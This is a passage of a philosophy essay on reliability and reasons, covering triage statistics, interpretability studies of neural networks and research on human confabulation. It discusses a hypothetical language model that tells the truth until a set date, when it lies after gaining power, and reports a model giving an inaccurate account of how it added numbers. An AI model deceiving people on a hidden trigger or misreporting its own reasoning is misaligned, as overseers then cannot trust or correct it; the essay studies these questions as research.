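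Over a shorter period the funds looked more skilful. Of those in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, when chance would predict 25%. But in the same scorecard, 49% of the funds in the worst quarter from 2020 to 2022 were in the best quarter over the next three years, compared with 6% of the funds that had been in the best quarter. If investment styles go in and out of favour, that could explain both results without any manager having a lasting skill.

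Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His predictions came true, so counting his successes would have made him look like an expert. Something similar could happen in triage if doctors admit patients partly because the nurse has marked them as urgent.

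Triage only partly meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a fairly regular environment, but a triage nurse seldom learns what happens to her patients. They also cite a review that listed nurses both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it, because nurses were skilled at some tasks and not at others. They think most professional expertise is uneven in this way. Someone with a good overall success rate may therefore still do a particular task badly.

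### One record, two success rates

Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 of the nurse's decisions and finds that 95% were right. It then looks separately at the 100 patients who came in with stomach pain.

| Patients | Decisions | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach pain | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| Everything else | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

People with stomach pain are a tenth of the patients but suffer almost two-thirds of the mistakes. The chicken-sexers' mistakes may also be concentrated in rare cases. The professionals averaged only 72% on the 18 pictures, most of which showed rare and difficult types. Their average rises to 84% if each picture is weighted by how common its type is. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the experts still fell short of their usual accuracy because they were judging pictures instead of live birds.

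If the woman in the waiting room, who has stomach pain, asks how far she can trust the nurse's decision about her, both 95% and 68% are true answers. Goldman saw this difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Only a type of process has a success rate, and any decision belongs to many types, some broad and some narrow. If we describe the process so narrowly that it happens only once, its success rate must be either 100% or 0%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* draws a related distinction between global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand.

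The hospital should tell the woman the 68% figure if it knows that figure or could easily find it. The 95% figure would mislead her, because it comes mostly from patients whose complaints the nurse handles much better. She could ask for a figure for a still narrower group, but at some point there are too few cases to learn from. Even with 100 cases, a result of 68% is compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 58% to 76%. The group must also share a feature that might plausibly affect the nurse's accuracy, such as stomach pain. Arriving on a Tuesday probably wouldn't affect it.

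The overall figure is useful instead for deciding whether to adopt the procedure at all. Suppose a second nurse is right about 94% of patients in both groups. Using her for all 1,000 patients would mean 26 more correct decisions for people with stomach pain but 36 fewer for everyone else. The hospital might prefer the first nurse for her higher total, or the second because she spreads the risk more fairly. But since it can tell who has stomach pain, it can send those patients to the second nurse and the rest to the first, and get 976 decisions right. Once that option is available, the 95% total does little to justify leaving the woman with a 68% chance of a correct decision.

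### The objection from statistical evidence

A high success rate may not be enough to justify how a particular person is treated. In one version of a well-known example from legal philosophy, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 50 have bought tickets. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the ticket price. The probability that he sneaked in is 95%, yet many people think it would be wrong for a court to make him pay on that evidence alone. They are much less troubled if a witness who is right 95% of the time says she saw him climb the fence.

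The difference might be sensitivity to the facts, which Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, as Beddor describes it, requires of a belief. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. If the spectator had bought a ticket, the same attendance figures would have counted against him just as strongly, but the witness would probably have said something different.

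The same fault could lie behind the stomach-pain figures. Suppose 68 of those 100 patients could safely wait and the other 32 could not. A nurse who told all 100 to wait without examining anyone would be right 68% of the time, but she would leave all 32 urgent patients waiting. Another nurse might check each patient's pulse and skin and also be right 68% of the time. The woman has a stronger complaint against the first nurse, because nothing about her condition could have changed that nurse's decision.

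A defender of learned procedures can reply that deliberation relies on generalisations too. A doctor who thinks for ten minutes about the woman's pain has to draw on what such pain usually means in patients with her other symptoms. Even the court's trust in the witness depends on how often witnesses are right. Careful thought about an individual also doesn't always lead to better decisions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

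Kahneman and Klein also describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test and turned those weights into a formula for each clinician. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the clinicians had usable generalisations but applied them inconsistently, so their attention to each case made their judgements less accurate overall.

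This reply shows that deliberated decisions aren't free of statistics. One can still demand that the facts about the woman be able to change the outcome, but a learned procedure can meet that demand as well as a deliberated one. The rodeo case also differs from triage because a court can dismiss the claim, whereas the nurse has to put somebody first. She can't wait for certainty, so acting on a probability is easier to defend in triage than in court. Deliberation has an advantage when a patient is unlike those in the record. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and a nurse who notices this has good reason to stop and think.

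### Relying on a procedure and defending its result

The hospital has to decide whether to rely on a procedure before it knows which patients it will treat, so it should consider the success rates, how the mistakes are distributed across different groups, and the alternatives. It can be justified in relying on a procedure that it expects to be wrong 50 times in 1,000, provided that patients and treatments have not changed much since it collected the record.

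To defend one result, someone has to show what favoured the man over the woman. If the nurse is right about 98% of patients like him, that is good evidence that something about him meant he should be seen quickly, but it doesn't show what. Similarly, the sexers' accuracy was good evidence that male and female chicks differed visibly, even for psychologists who had studied the pictures for years without seeing how. So even if a good record entitles the hospital to trust a procedure that nobody can explain, the woman can learn from it only that there was probably a reason for favouring the man.

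The correctness of a result does not show whether relying on the procedure was justified. Suppose the hospital knew about the 68% figure before the woman arrived, and the second nurse was free. The hospital was then unjustified in leaving the decision about her to the first nurse, even though the man was having a heart attack and the first nurse was right to send him through.

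## Looking for reasons inside a trained network

A hospital can examine its triage model in a way it could never examine a nurse. An investigator can record all the activity inside the model as it ranks the man and the woman, alter one part of that activity, and run the same comparison again. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behaviour, relies heavily on experiments like this. From them, the woman might learn what it was about the man that put him first, which she can't learn from a good track record.

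### What an investigator would have to find

Suppose the investigator suspects that the model put the man first because of his grey skin. For that to be the model's motivating reason, and not just one cause of the ranking, four things would have to be true:

1. Something inside the model represents the fact that his skin is grey.
2. This representation helps to cause the ranking, so that changing it can change the order.
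3. It does so by a route that makes the ranking sensible, for instance by raising the model's estimate of how much danger he is in.
4. It works in much the same way for other patients, however the clerk words the entry.

The demand for a sensible route excludes cases like Davidson's climber, whose hands slipped because he thought of letting go. Similarly, a quirk of training might make the word "grey" raise the model's estimate of how long a patient had been waiting. Grey skin would then lead to the right ranking by a route unrelated to illness. The demand for stability excludes flukes, such as when a model responds to "grey" but not to "ashen" because it is responding to the word rather than the man's skin.

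This list is closer to Arpaly's and Railton's views than to Korsgaard's, because it doesn't require the model to recognise grey skin as a reason. Anyone who thinks that acting for a reason requires recognising it as one will want more evidence than these experiments provide.

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect five tests from rival theories. An internal state should carry information about the thing it represents, help to cause behaviour, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. It should belong to a set of states whose relations mirror those between the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Finally, it should come from a process that selected it to represent that thing, which is close to Dretske's account of learning. They argue that language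 models pass all five tests. They add that passing is a matter of degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may pass some to some extent.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 example in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, was never shown the rules or a board. Yet probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

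That doesn't prove that the model uses the board. Its activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from the moves. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that, in general, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists confusing the two among the field's common failures. A probe might likewise find a patient's hair colour in the triage model's activations just because the clerk had typed it in.

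Researchers therefore edit the activations so that a probe would classify a white square as black, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its next move fits the altered board. Othello-GPT's moves changed as expected. In other experiments that Millière and Buckner report, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

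A successful intervention shows that a representation matters, but not how the network uses it to reach an answer. Later work on Othello-GPT suggested that it picks its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make it behave less like something with a mind. A triage model that worked the same way might have one rule for grey-faced men over sixty who mention indigestion, and another for grey-faced women who mention their backs. The investigator could show that grey skin affected the man's ranking and still find no single route from grey skin to danger to priority.

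### Planning in a network that learned by trial and error

A neural network that learns from reward can store much more than a table of values. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

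The network was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what a move would lead to. It did three rounds of internal calculation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such networks play better when given extra time before moving, which looks like planning but might come from good rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the network counted as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

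They trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. The right answers depended on the network's later moves. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so they were reading information the network had already computed.

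The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive rounds of calculation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds, the arrows came to match the player's later moves more closely.

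To test whether the arrows guided the moves, the researchers used 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. On that route, the researchers added to the network's activations the pattern that the probes associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

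| Layer edited | Player's route, probe's pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes read out a new path along the long route after the edits, as we would expect if the edits had changed the network's plan rather than just making some squares repellent. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from watching the arrows change in selected levels.

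Training by reward alone could produce this because a reward changes the connections that calculate each choice from the position on the board, whereas in a table it can change only the number stored for an action. Training therefore strengthens whatever calculation tends to lead to good moves. Sokoban has too many positions to memorise, and mistakes are often permanent, so a calculation that looks ahead will earn more reward than one that doesn't. Bush and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that the arrows became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time. "Model-free" therefore describes how the network learned, and may be a poor description of how it now chooses.

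If someone asks why the player walked away from a box, "to get behind it and push it to the far target" could be a true answer, because the network represents the later push, editing such representations changes what the network does, and the push makes sense of the walk. The arrows were also found in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, which is some evidence of stability.

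We can't assume the triage model plans too. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether networks generally learn to plan across environments. Ranking two patients takes one step, so training may never have rewarded the model for looking further ahead.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reaches an answer and then ask the model to explain itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the idea of Texas or a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer, and tested the result by intervening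 in the original model.

Given 36 + 59, the model used two pathways at once. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other handled only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

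The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They checked which features were active when the sum came up in that conversation, and found the same ones as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and separately developed the pathways that do the adding through training on answers.

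The model's account is partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of the carried 1. The account is still a good normative reason for believing the answer, even though it is an inaccurate report of how the model reached it. Carrying the 1 proves that the sum is 95, while knowing that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5 doesn't prove it unless we also know how near. A triage model that could talk might likewise tell the woman about the man's grey skin when something else had moved him up the list.

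The mismatch concerns only the model's method, because the researchers asked how it got its answer, not what it was trying to do. Kalis and Ometto would compare the model to the ball players who are wrong about how a ball moves but know that they are running to catch it. A false account of its method doesn't show that the model would be wrong about its aims, or that it has any. Other experiments address the separate question of how often people and models misreport the considerations that influenced them.

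The feature for adding 6 and 9 also illustrates stability, since it did the same job even where nobody had asked for a sum. It was active in tables of astronomical observations and in columns of costs, wherever the next number depended on such a sum. In one reference to a journal article, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

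Most attempts don't give such clear results. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. Among other problems, they note that a leading method for finding features can give different features when researchers repeat it from a different random starting point. They also think it is unclear whether existing methods can catch the most serious failures. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) noted that the field had no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and that hardly anyone used its methods outside research. The woman's hospital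 would probably have to rely on cruder checks, such as changing the man's symptoms one at a time.

### When several explanations fit

In a 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that even perfect access to a network would not reveal what it has learned. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well, and the same problem arises with any later date. Since there are endless such rules and researchers can run only so many tests, Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably tell which one a model has learned.

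Nelson Goodman posed the same riddle about ordinary predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with doughnuts. Every good doughnut so far is evidence that all doughnuts are delicious, but it is equally good evidence that they are all "schmelicious", meaning delicious if made and eaten before 2028 and inedible afterwards. Nobody expects doughnuts to become inedible in 2028, but it is hard to say why the evidence favours the first view.

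An obvious objection is that the same argument would make people's reasons unknowable too. The nurse's whole career fits the rule "call the sickest patient first until next Tuesday", but we don't conclude that we can't know her reasons. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that the general claim that evidence underdetermines theory depends on an impoverished account of how evidence supports theories. Two theories can fit the same observations without being equally well supported by them. Arvan accepts part of the comparison with people and recommends that we control AI as we control each other, through policing and incentives.

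Looking inside the network also helps more than Arvan allows. The two rules produce the same behaviour until the date arrives, but they need different mechanisms. A model that will start lying on a certain date must have some way to detect the date and use it to determine whether to lie. An investigator can look for that mechanism, or can tell the model that the date has come and see whether it lies. These tests can't rule out every possible trigger, and Arvan is right that no finite set of tests guarantees how a model will behave in every future situation. But the woman doesn't need such a guarantee, because she is asking what made the difference on one afternoon.

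Experiments on real networks raise a more worrying version of the objection. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests on networks that had learned simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found several different parts of a network that could each reproduce its behaviour, and more than one interpretation of the same part. Several different algorithms also passed the causal tests. So interventions don't always single out one explanation, even in a tiny network that researchers can inspect completely. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explanations that fit the tested cases equally well can also differ without limit in what they predict for new ones.

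That disagreement gives the investigator something to test. If one explanation is that the triage model favours urgent patients and another is that it favours patients who live alone, the investigator can test it on an urgent patient who lives with a large family. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes explanation for specialists as repeated testing with a range of methods, in which researchers refine their theories as they go. Some rival explanations don't need to be separated. If two circuits both carry information about grey skin to the ranking, the woman gets the same answer whichever one the investigator picks. The choice matters when the explanations involve different considerations. If no available test can tell those explanations apart, the hospital should tell her that it doesn't know which consideration influenced the model.

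### Whether a network can have reasons at all

Even if the investigator finds everything on the list, Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that a language model is guided by reasons. The argument starts from moral responsibility, which Keshet thinks requires an agent that can commit itself to an action, treat the action as its own, and stand by it or repudiate it. On this view, such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and language models lack it, as thermometers do. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is, since its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way.

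To produce text, the network calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program then selects one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that random selection isn't choice. Keshet also argues that a model doesn't deliberate when it writes out several solutions and picks one, because it doesn't treat them as competing reasons. A model can state that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without regarding either statement as binding.

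Keshet is right that randomness isn't choosing, but the random step comes last. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku had made 95 the likely answer before that step. If a network responds to considerations, it does so while calculating the probabilities, and how a program then picks a word has little bearing on that.

The argument also relies on these models learning by predicting text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts words because its first stage of training rewarded only that. Later training rewards other things, such as helpful answers, and in any case the goal of training doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict moves, but it learned to keep track of the board.

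Experiments can therefore test part of Keshet's view that statistical correlations govern what a model does and that the model has no control that responds to reasons. If editing the representation of grey skin changes the triage model's rankings in sensible ways across many patients, a consideration is guiding those rankings, even though the model, like the nurse, learned about grey skin from correlations.

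But Keshet could accept all these results and still say that the grey skin means nothing to the model. No probe or intervention can settle that, since both sides expect the same results. We would need an account of what makes a state meaningful to its owner, one that explains why the nurse's thoughts are meaningful in this way and the thermometer's reading is not. Keshet takes no position on how physical processes could give a state intrinsic meaning, so an investigator cannot learn from Keshet what to look for.

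Adams and Dickinson's experiment suggests that a rat can press a lever in order to get a particular food, but nobody blames the rat for pressing it. A network might similarly act for a reason without being able to answer for what it does. Keshet's conclusion that people and institutions remain responsible for these systems could therefore be true even if the systems have motivating reasons.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic to language models but don't reach a verdict on whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if those best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Representationalists hold that it needs internal states with the right content and the right role in producing its behaviour. Programming agents built on language models give interpretationists some reason to attribute beliefs and desires,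 since these agents break a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. For representationalists, probes and interventions provide directly relevant evidence, but that evidence has to show that the internal states guide action as beliefs and desires do.

They think the biggest threat on either view is instability. A small change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say what the model believes or wants. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation.

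If each conversation creates a new agent, as the first reply holds, then the agent the woman questions this evening can't take responsibility for what another did this afternoon. The second reply needs independent evidence of the goal, perhaps from inside the network, because almost any behaviour can look like an attempt to please someone. Researchers can measure instability more easily by rewording the same request many times and seeing what changes, as a hospital could do with the clerk's notes.

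The addition study has less bearing on the dispute than it seems to. It shows that a model's fluent explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence of what caused that behaviour, which supports Keshet's point that a model can produce moral arguments without being a moral agent. But it doesn't show that the model had no reasons, because someone can act for a reason and still misstate it, as Huckleberry Finn would have done if asked why he lied.

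If the investigator finds that the man's grey skin raised the model's estimate of his danger, and that this moved him ahead, the hospital can tell the woman so without waiting for philosophers to agree or claiming that the model has a mind. His grey skin would then be an explanatory reason and also a fact that counts in favour of moving him ahead. Somebody at the hospital would still have to take responsibility for the answer, because no experiment has shown that the model can.

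## What people and language models say about behaviour they did not deliberate about

The woman asks the nurse why the man went first. "He was grey and sweating," the nurse says, "and that can mean a heart attack." Her answer could be a report of what made her call him. It could be a reconstruction, a good case for calling him that she put together afterwards. Or it could be a commitment to treat the next patient who looks like that the same way. People who ask "why?" usually assume they are getting a report, and psychologists have spent half a century testing whether they are.

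### Explaining a choice one has just made

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

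In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs were meant to make a particular answer to a later question more likely. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

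People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students whose copies lacked the description predicted almost exactly the same effect.

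Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were relying on the same general ideas about what moves readers. On this theory, people explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, and they are right whenever the real cause happens to be plausible. An older experiment by Norman Maier suggests that even a correct report can be a lucky guess. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he brushed past one cord and set it swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third credited the swinging cord. But everyone who had first seen a different, useless hint credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

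If the theory is right, the nurse's answer may well be true, since grey skin is a plausible reason for hurrying. But the woman could have learned as much by asking any other nurse what usually makes nurses hurry.

### How far these results reach

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review of earlier research was selective, and that their own data don't hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what kind of answer an experimenter wants. Such cues might have affected answers in the shop, because someone who has just judged the quality of stockings for a researcher will probably feel that a reason ought to be about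 quality.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects, more basically, that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they are aware of the process itself. Suppose a shopper handles all four pairs and picks the last because it feels smoothest. Its position may explain why it felt smoothest. "It felt smoothest" is still a true report of the shopper's motivating reason, while position is an explanatory reason that the shopper could not observe. Similarly, an earlier patient's death might make grey faces look more alarming to the nurse. She would still have acted on the man's grey skin, and the earlier death would explain why it alarmed her so much.

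More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options that differ in several respects, such as homes to rent. Participants made a series of choices and then said how they thought they had made them. The researchers used computer models to infer from the choices which method each person had followed. Across five studies, the accuracy of participants' reports varied widely, but it was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

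The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different influences. Hardly anyone would count the position of a pair of stockings as a reason to buy it, so people don't think to look for its influence. Morris and colleagues asked about features of the options, as the woman does. The nurse may therefore be able to report fairly accurately how much weight she gives to skin colour and waiting time, but not how a patient who died years ago influences her. Even so, comparing homes feature by feature is probably closer to deliberation than glancing up from a desk is.

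### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment shows that many people's explanations left something out, but it can't show which individuals were wrong, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals whose explanations were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked the person why they had chosen it.

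People noticed at the time in only 46 of the 354 trials in which the faces were swapped, or 13%. Counting every sign that they had noticed, including what they said in an interview afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. People with unlimited time to look noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but even with dissimilar faces they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

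Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) also found it with tastes and smells. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers tried their choice again and explained it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

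Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between people's explanations of real and swapped choices. Some explanations of swapped choices mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman, so they can't be reports of the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, so some trace of the real choice must have survived. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Many explanations would have fitted either face.

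This is strong evidence that we can't recognise a true report by how confident or detailed it is, because people explain choices they never made with similar confidence and detail. It is much weaker evidence that everyday explanations are false. The participants were reasoning from false information about what they had chosen, given to them by an experimenter they had no reason to distrust. Outside a laboratory, people rarely receive false information of this kind.

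*People confabulate with high confidence* notes that researchers have extended choice blindness to economic, political and moral choices, but that people have also shown reasonable access to what drives their decisions. It suggests that people tend to confabulate, or sincerely make up an explanation, when the evidence in their own minds for a decision was weak. If so, the nurse's explanation deserves most suspicion when the two patients looked about equally ill. A hospital could check by showing her old records with the order of some pairs of patients reversed, and asking her to explain the choices shown. If she defended the reversed choices as fluently as her real ones, the fluency of her explanation about the man would be no reason to believe it.

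### Principles people follow but do not cite

People can also leave out the principle behind a judgement. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three principles that guide moral judgements:

1. Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by a failure to act.
2. Harm intended as the means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
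3. Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that does not.

Suppose a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In one version, that person just happens to be there. In another, the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the train saves them only because the one person's body stops it. Someone who thinks it is worse to divert the train in the second version may be following the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, without ever having put it into words.

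According to the abstract of the paper subtitled *Testing Three Principles of Harm*, people generally appealed to the first and third principles when they justified their judgements, but not to the second. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) investigated the same distinction in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, using a much larger set of answers that they collected online.

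This failing differs from the shoppers', because a justification can omit a principle without containing anything false. The results also show that people can't judge a principle by how readily it comes to mind. Philosophers have defended the distinction between means and side effects for centuries, yet people generally didn't mention it. They did mention physical contact, which many would hesitate to call important in itself. The nurse may likewise state a poor reason for her choice while responding to a good one she can't state.

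### Rationalisation as a useful fiction

People sometimes come to believe the explanations they invent. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, Greece and Thailand. Afterwards, those who thought they had chosen Greece liked it more, and those who thought they had chosen Thailand liked Greece less. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why natural selection would produce minds that do something that seems so foolish.

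Rationalisation, as Cushman defines it, starts from an act and constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. Cushman gives the example of a baby who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The baby has no belief that heights are dangerous. But if it concludes from its own behaviour that they are, it gains a true belief, because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where falls killed people. It can then use the belief in situations that don't trigger the instinct.

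Cushman calls this belief a useful fiction. It is false as an explanation of why the baby pulled back, but useful for later reasoning. Cushman thinks people can learn in the same way from their habits and the social norms they follow, since experience and culture have shaped these too.

The argument depends on where behaviour comes from. If people acted only on good reasoning or by mistake, rationalisation would do harm. Someone who wants a biscuit, believes the biscuits are in the kitchen and walks into the living room has made a mistake. Deciding that the biscuits must therefore be in the living room would be a second mistake. Rationalisation helps only if many acts that did not come from reasoning are nevertheless good.

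Older theories describe how rationalisation works but not its purpose. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find a mismatch between their actions and beliefs unpleasant, and change their beliefs to remove it. Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception holds that people work out their attitudes by watching what they do. Cushman's proposal is compatible with Festinger's mechanism but differs from Bem's account on one point. Bem thinks people try to discover the real causes of their behaviour, whereas Cushman thinks they create beliefs and desires they did not have before.

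Model-free learning seems to fit this theory well, because it doesn't store why an action has worked. If the nurse notices that she keeps hurrying people who look a certain way and concludes that they must be in danger, she has a belief she can teach to a trainee or check against hospital records. But critics who replied in the same journal objected that Cushman fails to show any habit suitable for rationalising, which leaves it unclear when rationalising a habit would improve anyone's reasoning.

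The objection is strong when applied to everyday habits. Someone who always drives home by the same road usually knows why, and has nothing to learn from the habit. A partial answer in Cushman's article is that adult behaviour is rarely pure habit. Most acts have several influences, and people can learn from the habit's contribution. This would explain why clean examples are hard to find, but it does not provide a clean example.

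Some nurses could detect infections in newborns but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers had to question them carefully to bring out what they knew. If the nurses had adopted the first explanation that made sense of their behaviour, they might have named the signs of infection in adults, which are sometimes the opposite of those in newborns.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, raise two further problems. Suppose that habit and other unnoticed influences lead someone to walk the dog along the road instead of the river, and the person concludes that the river must be frightening. The next day, the original influences remain and the fear adds to them. The person then avoids the river more strongly, needs a greater fear to explain it, and could end up terrified of a harmless path.

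The second problem is that people sometimes make their beliefs less accurate to fit their other attitudes. In an earlier study by Stanford and colleagues, people thought that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same.

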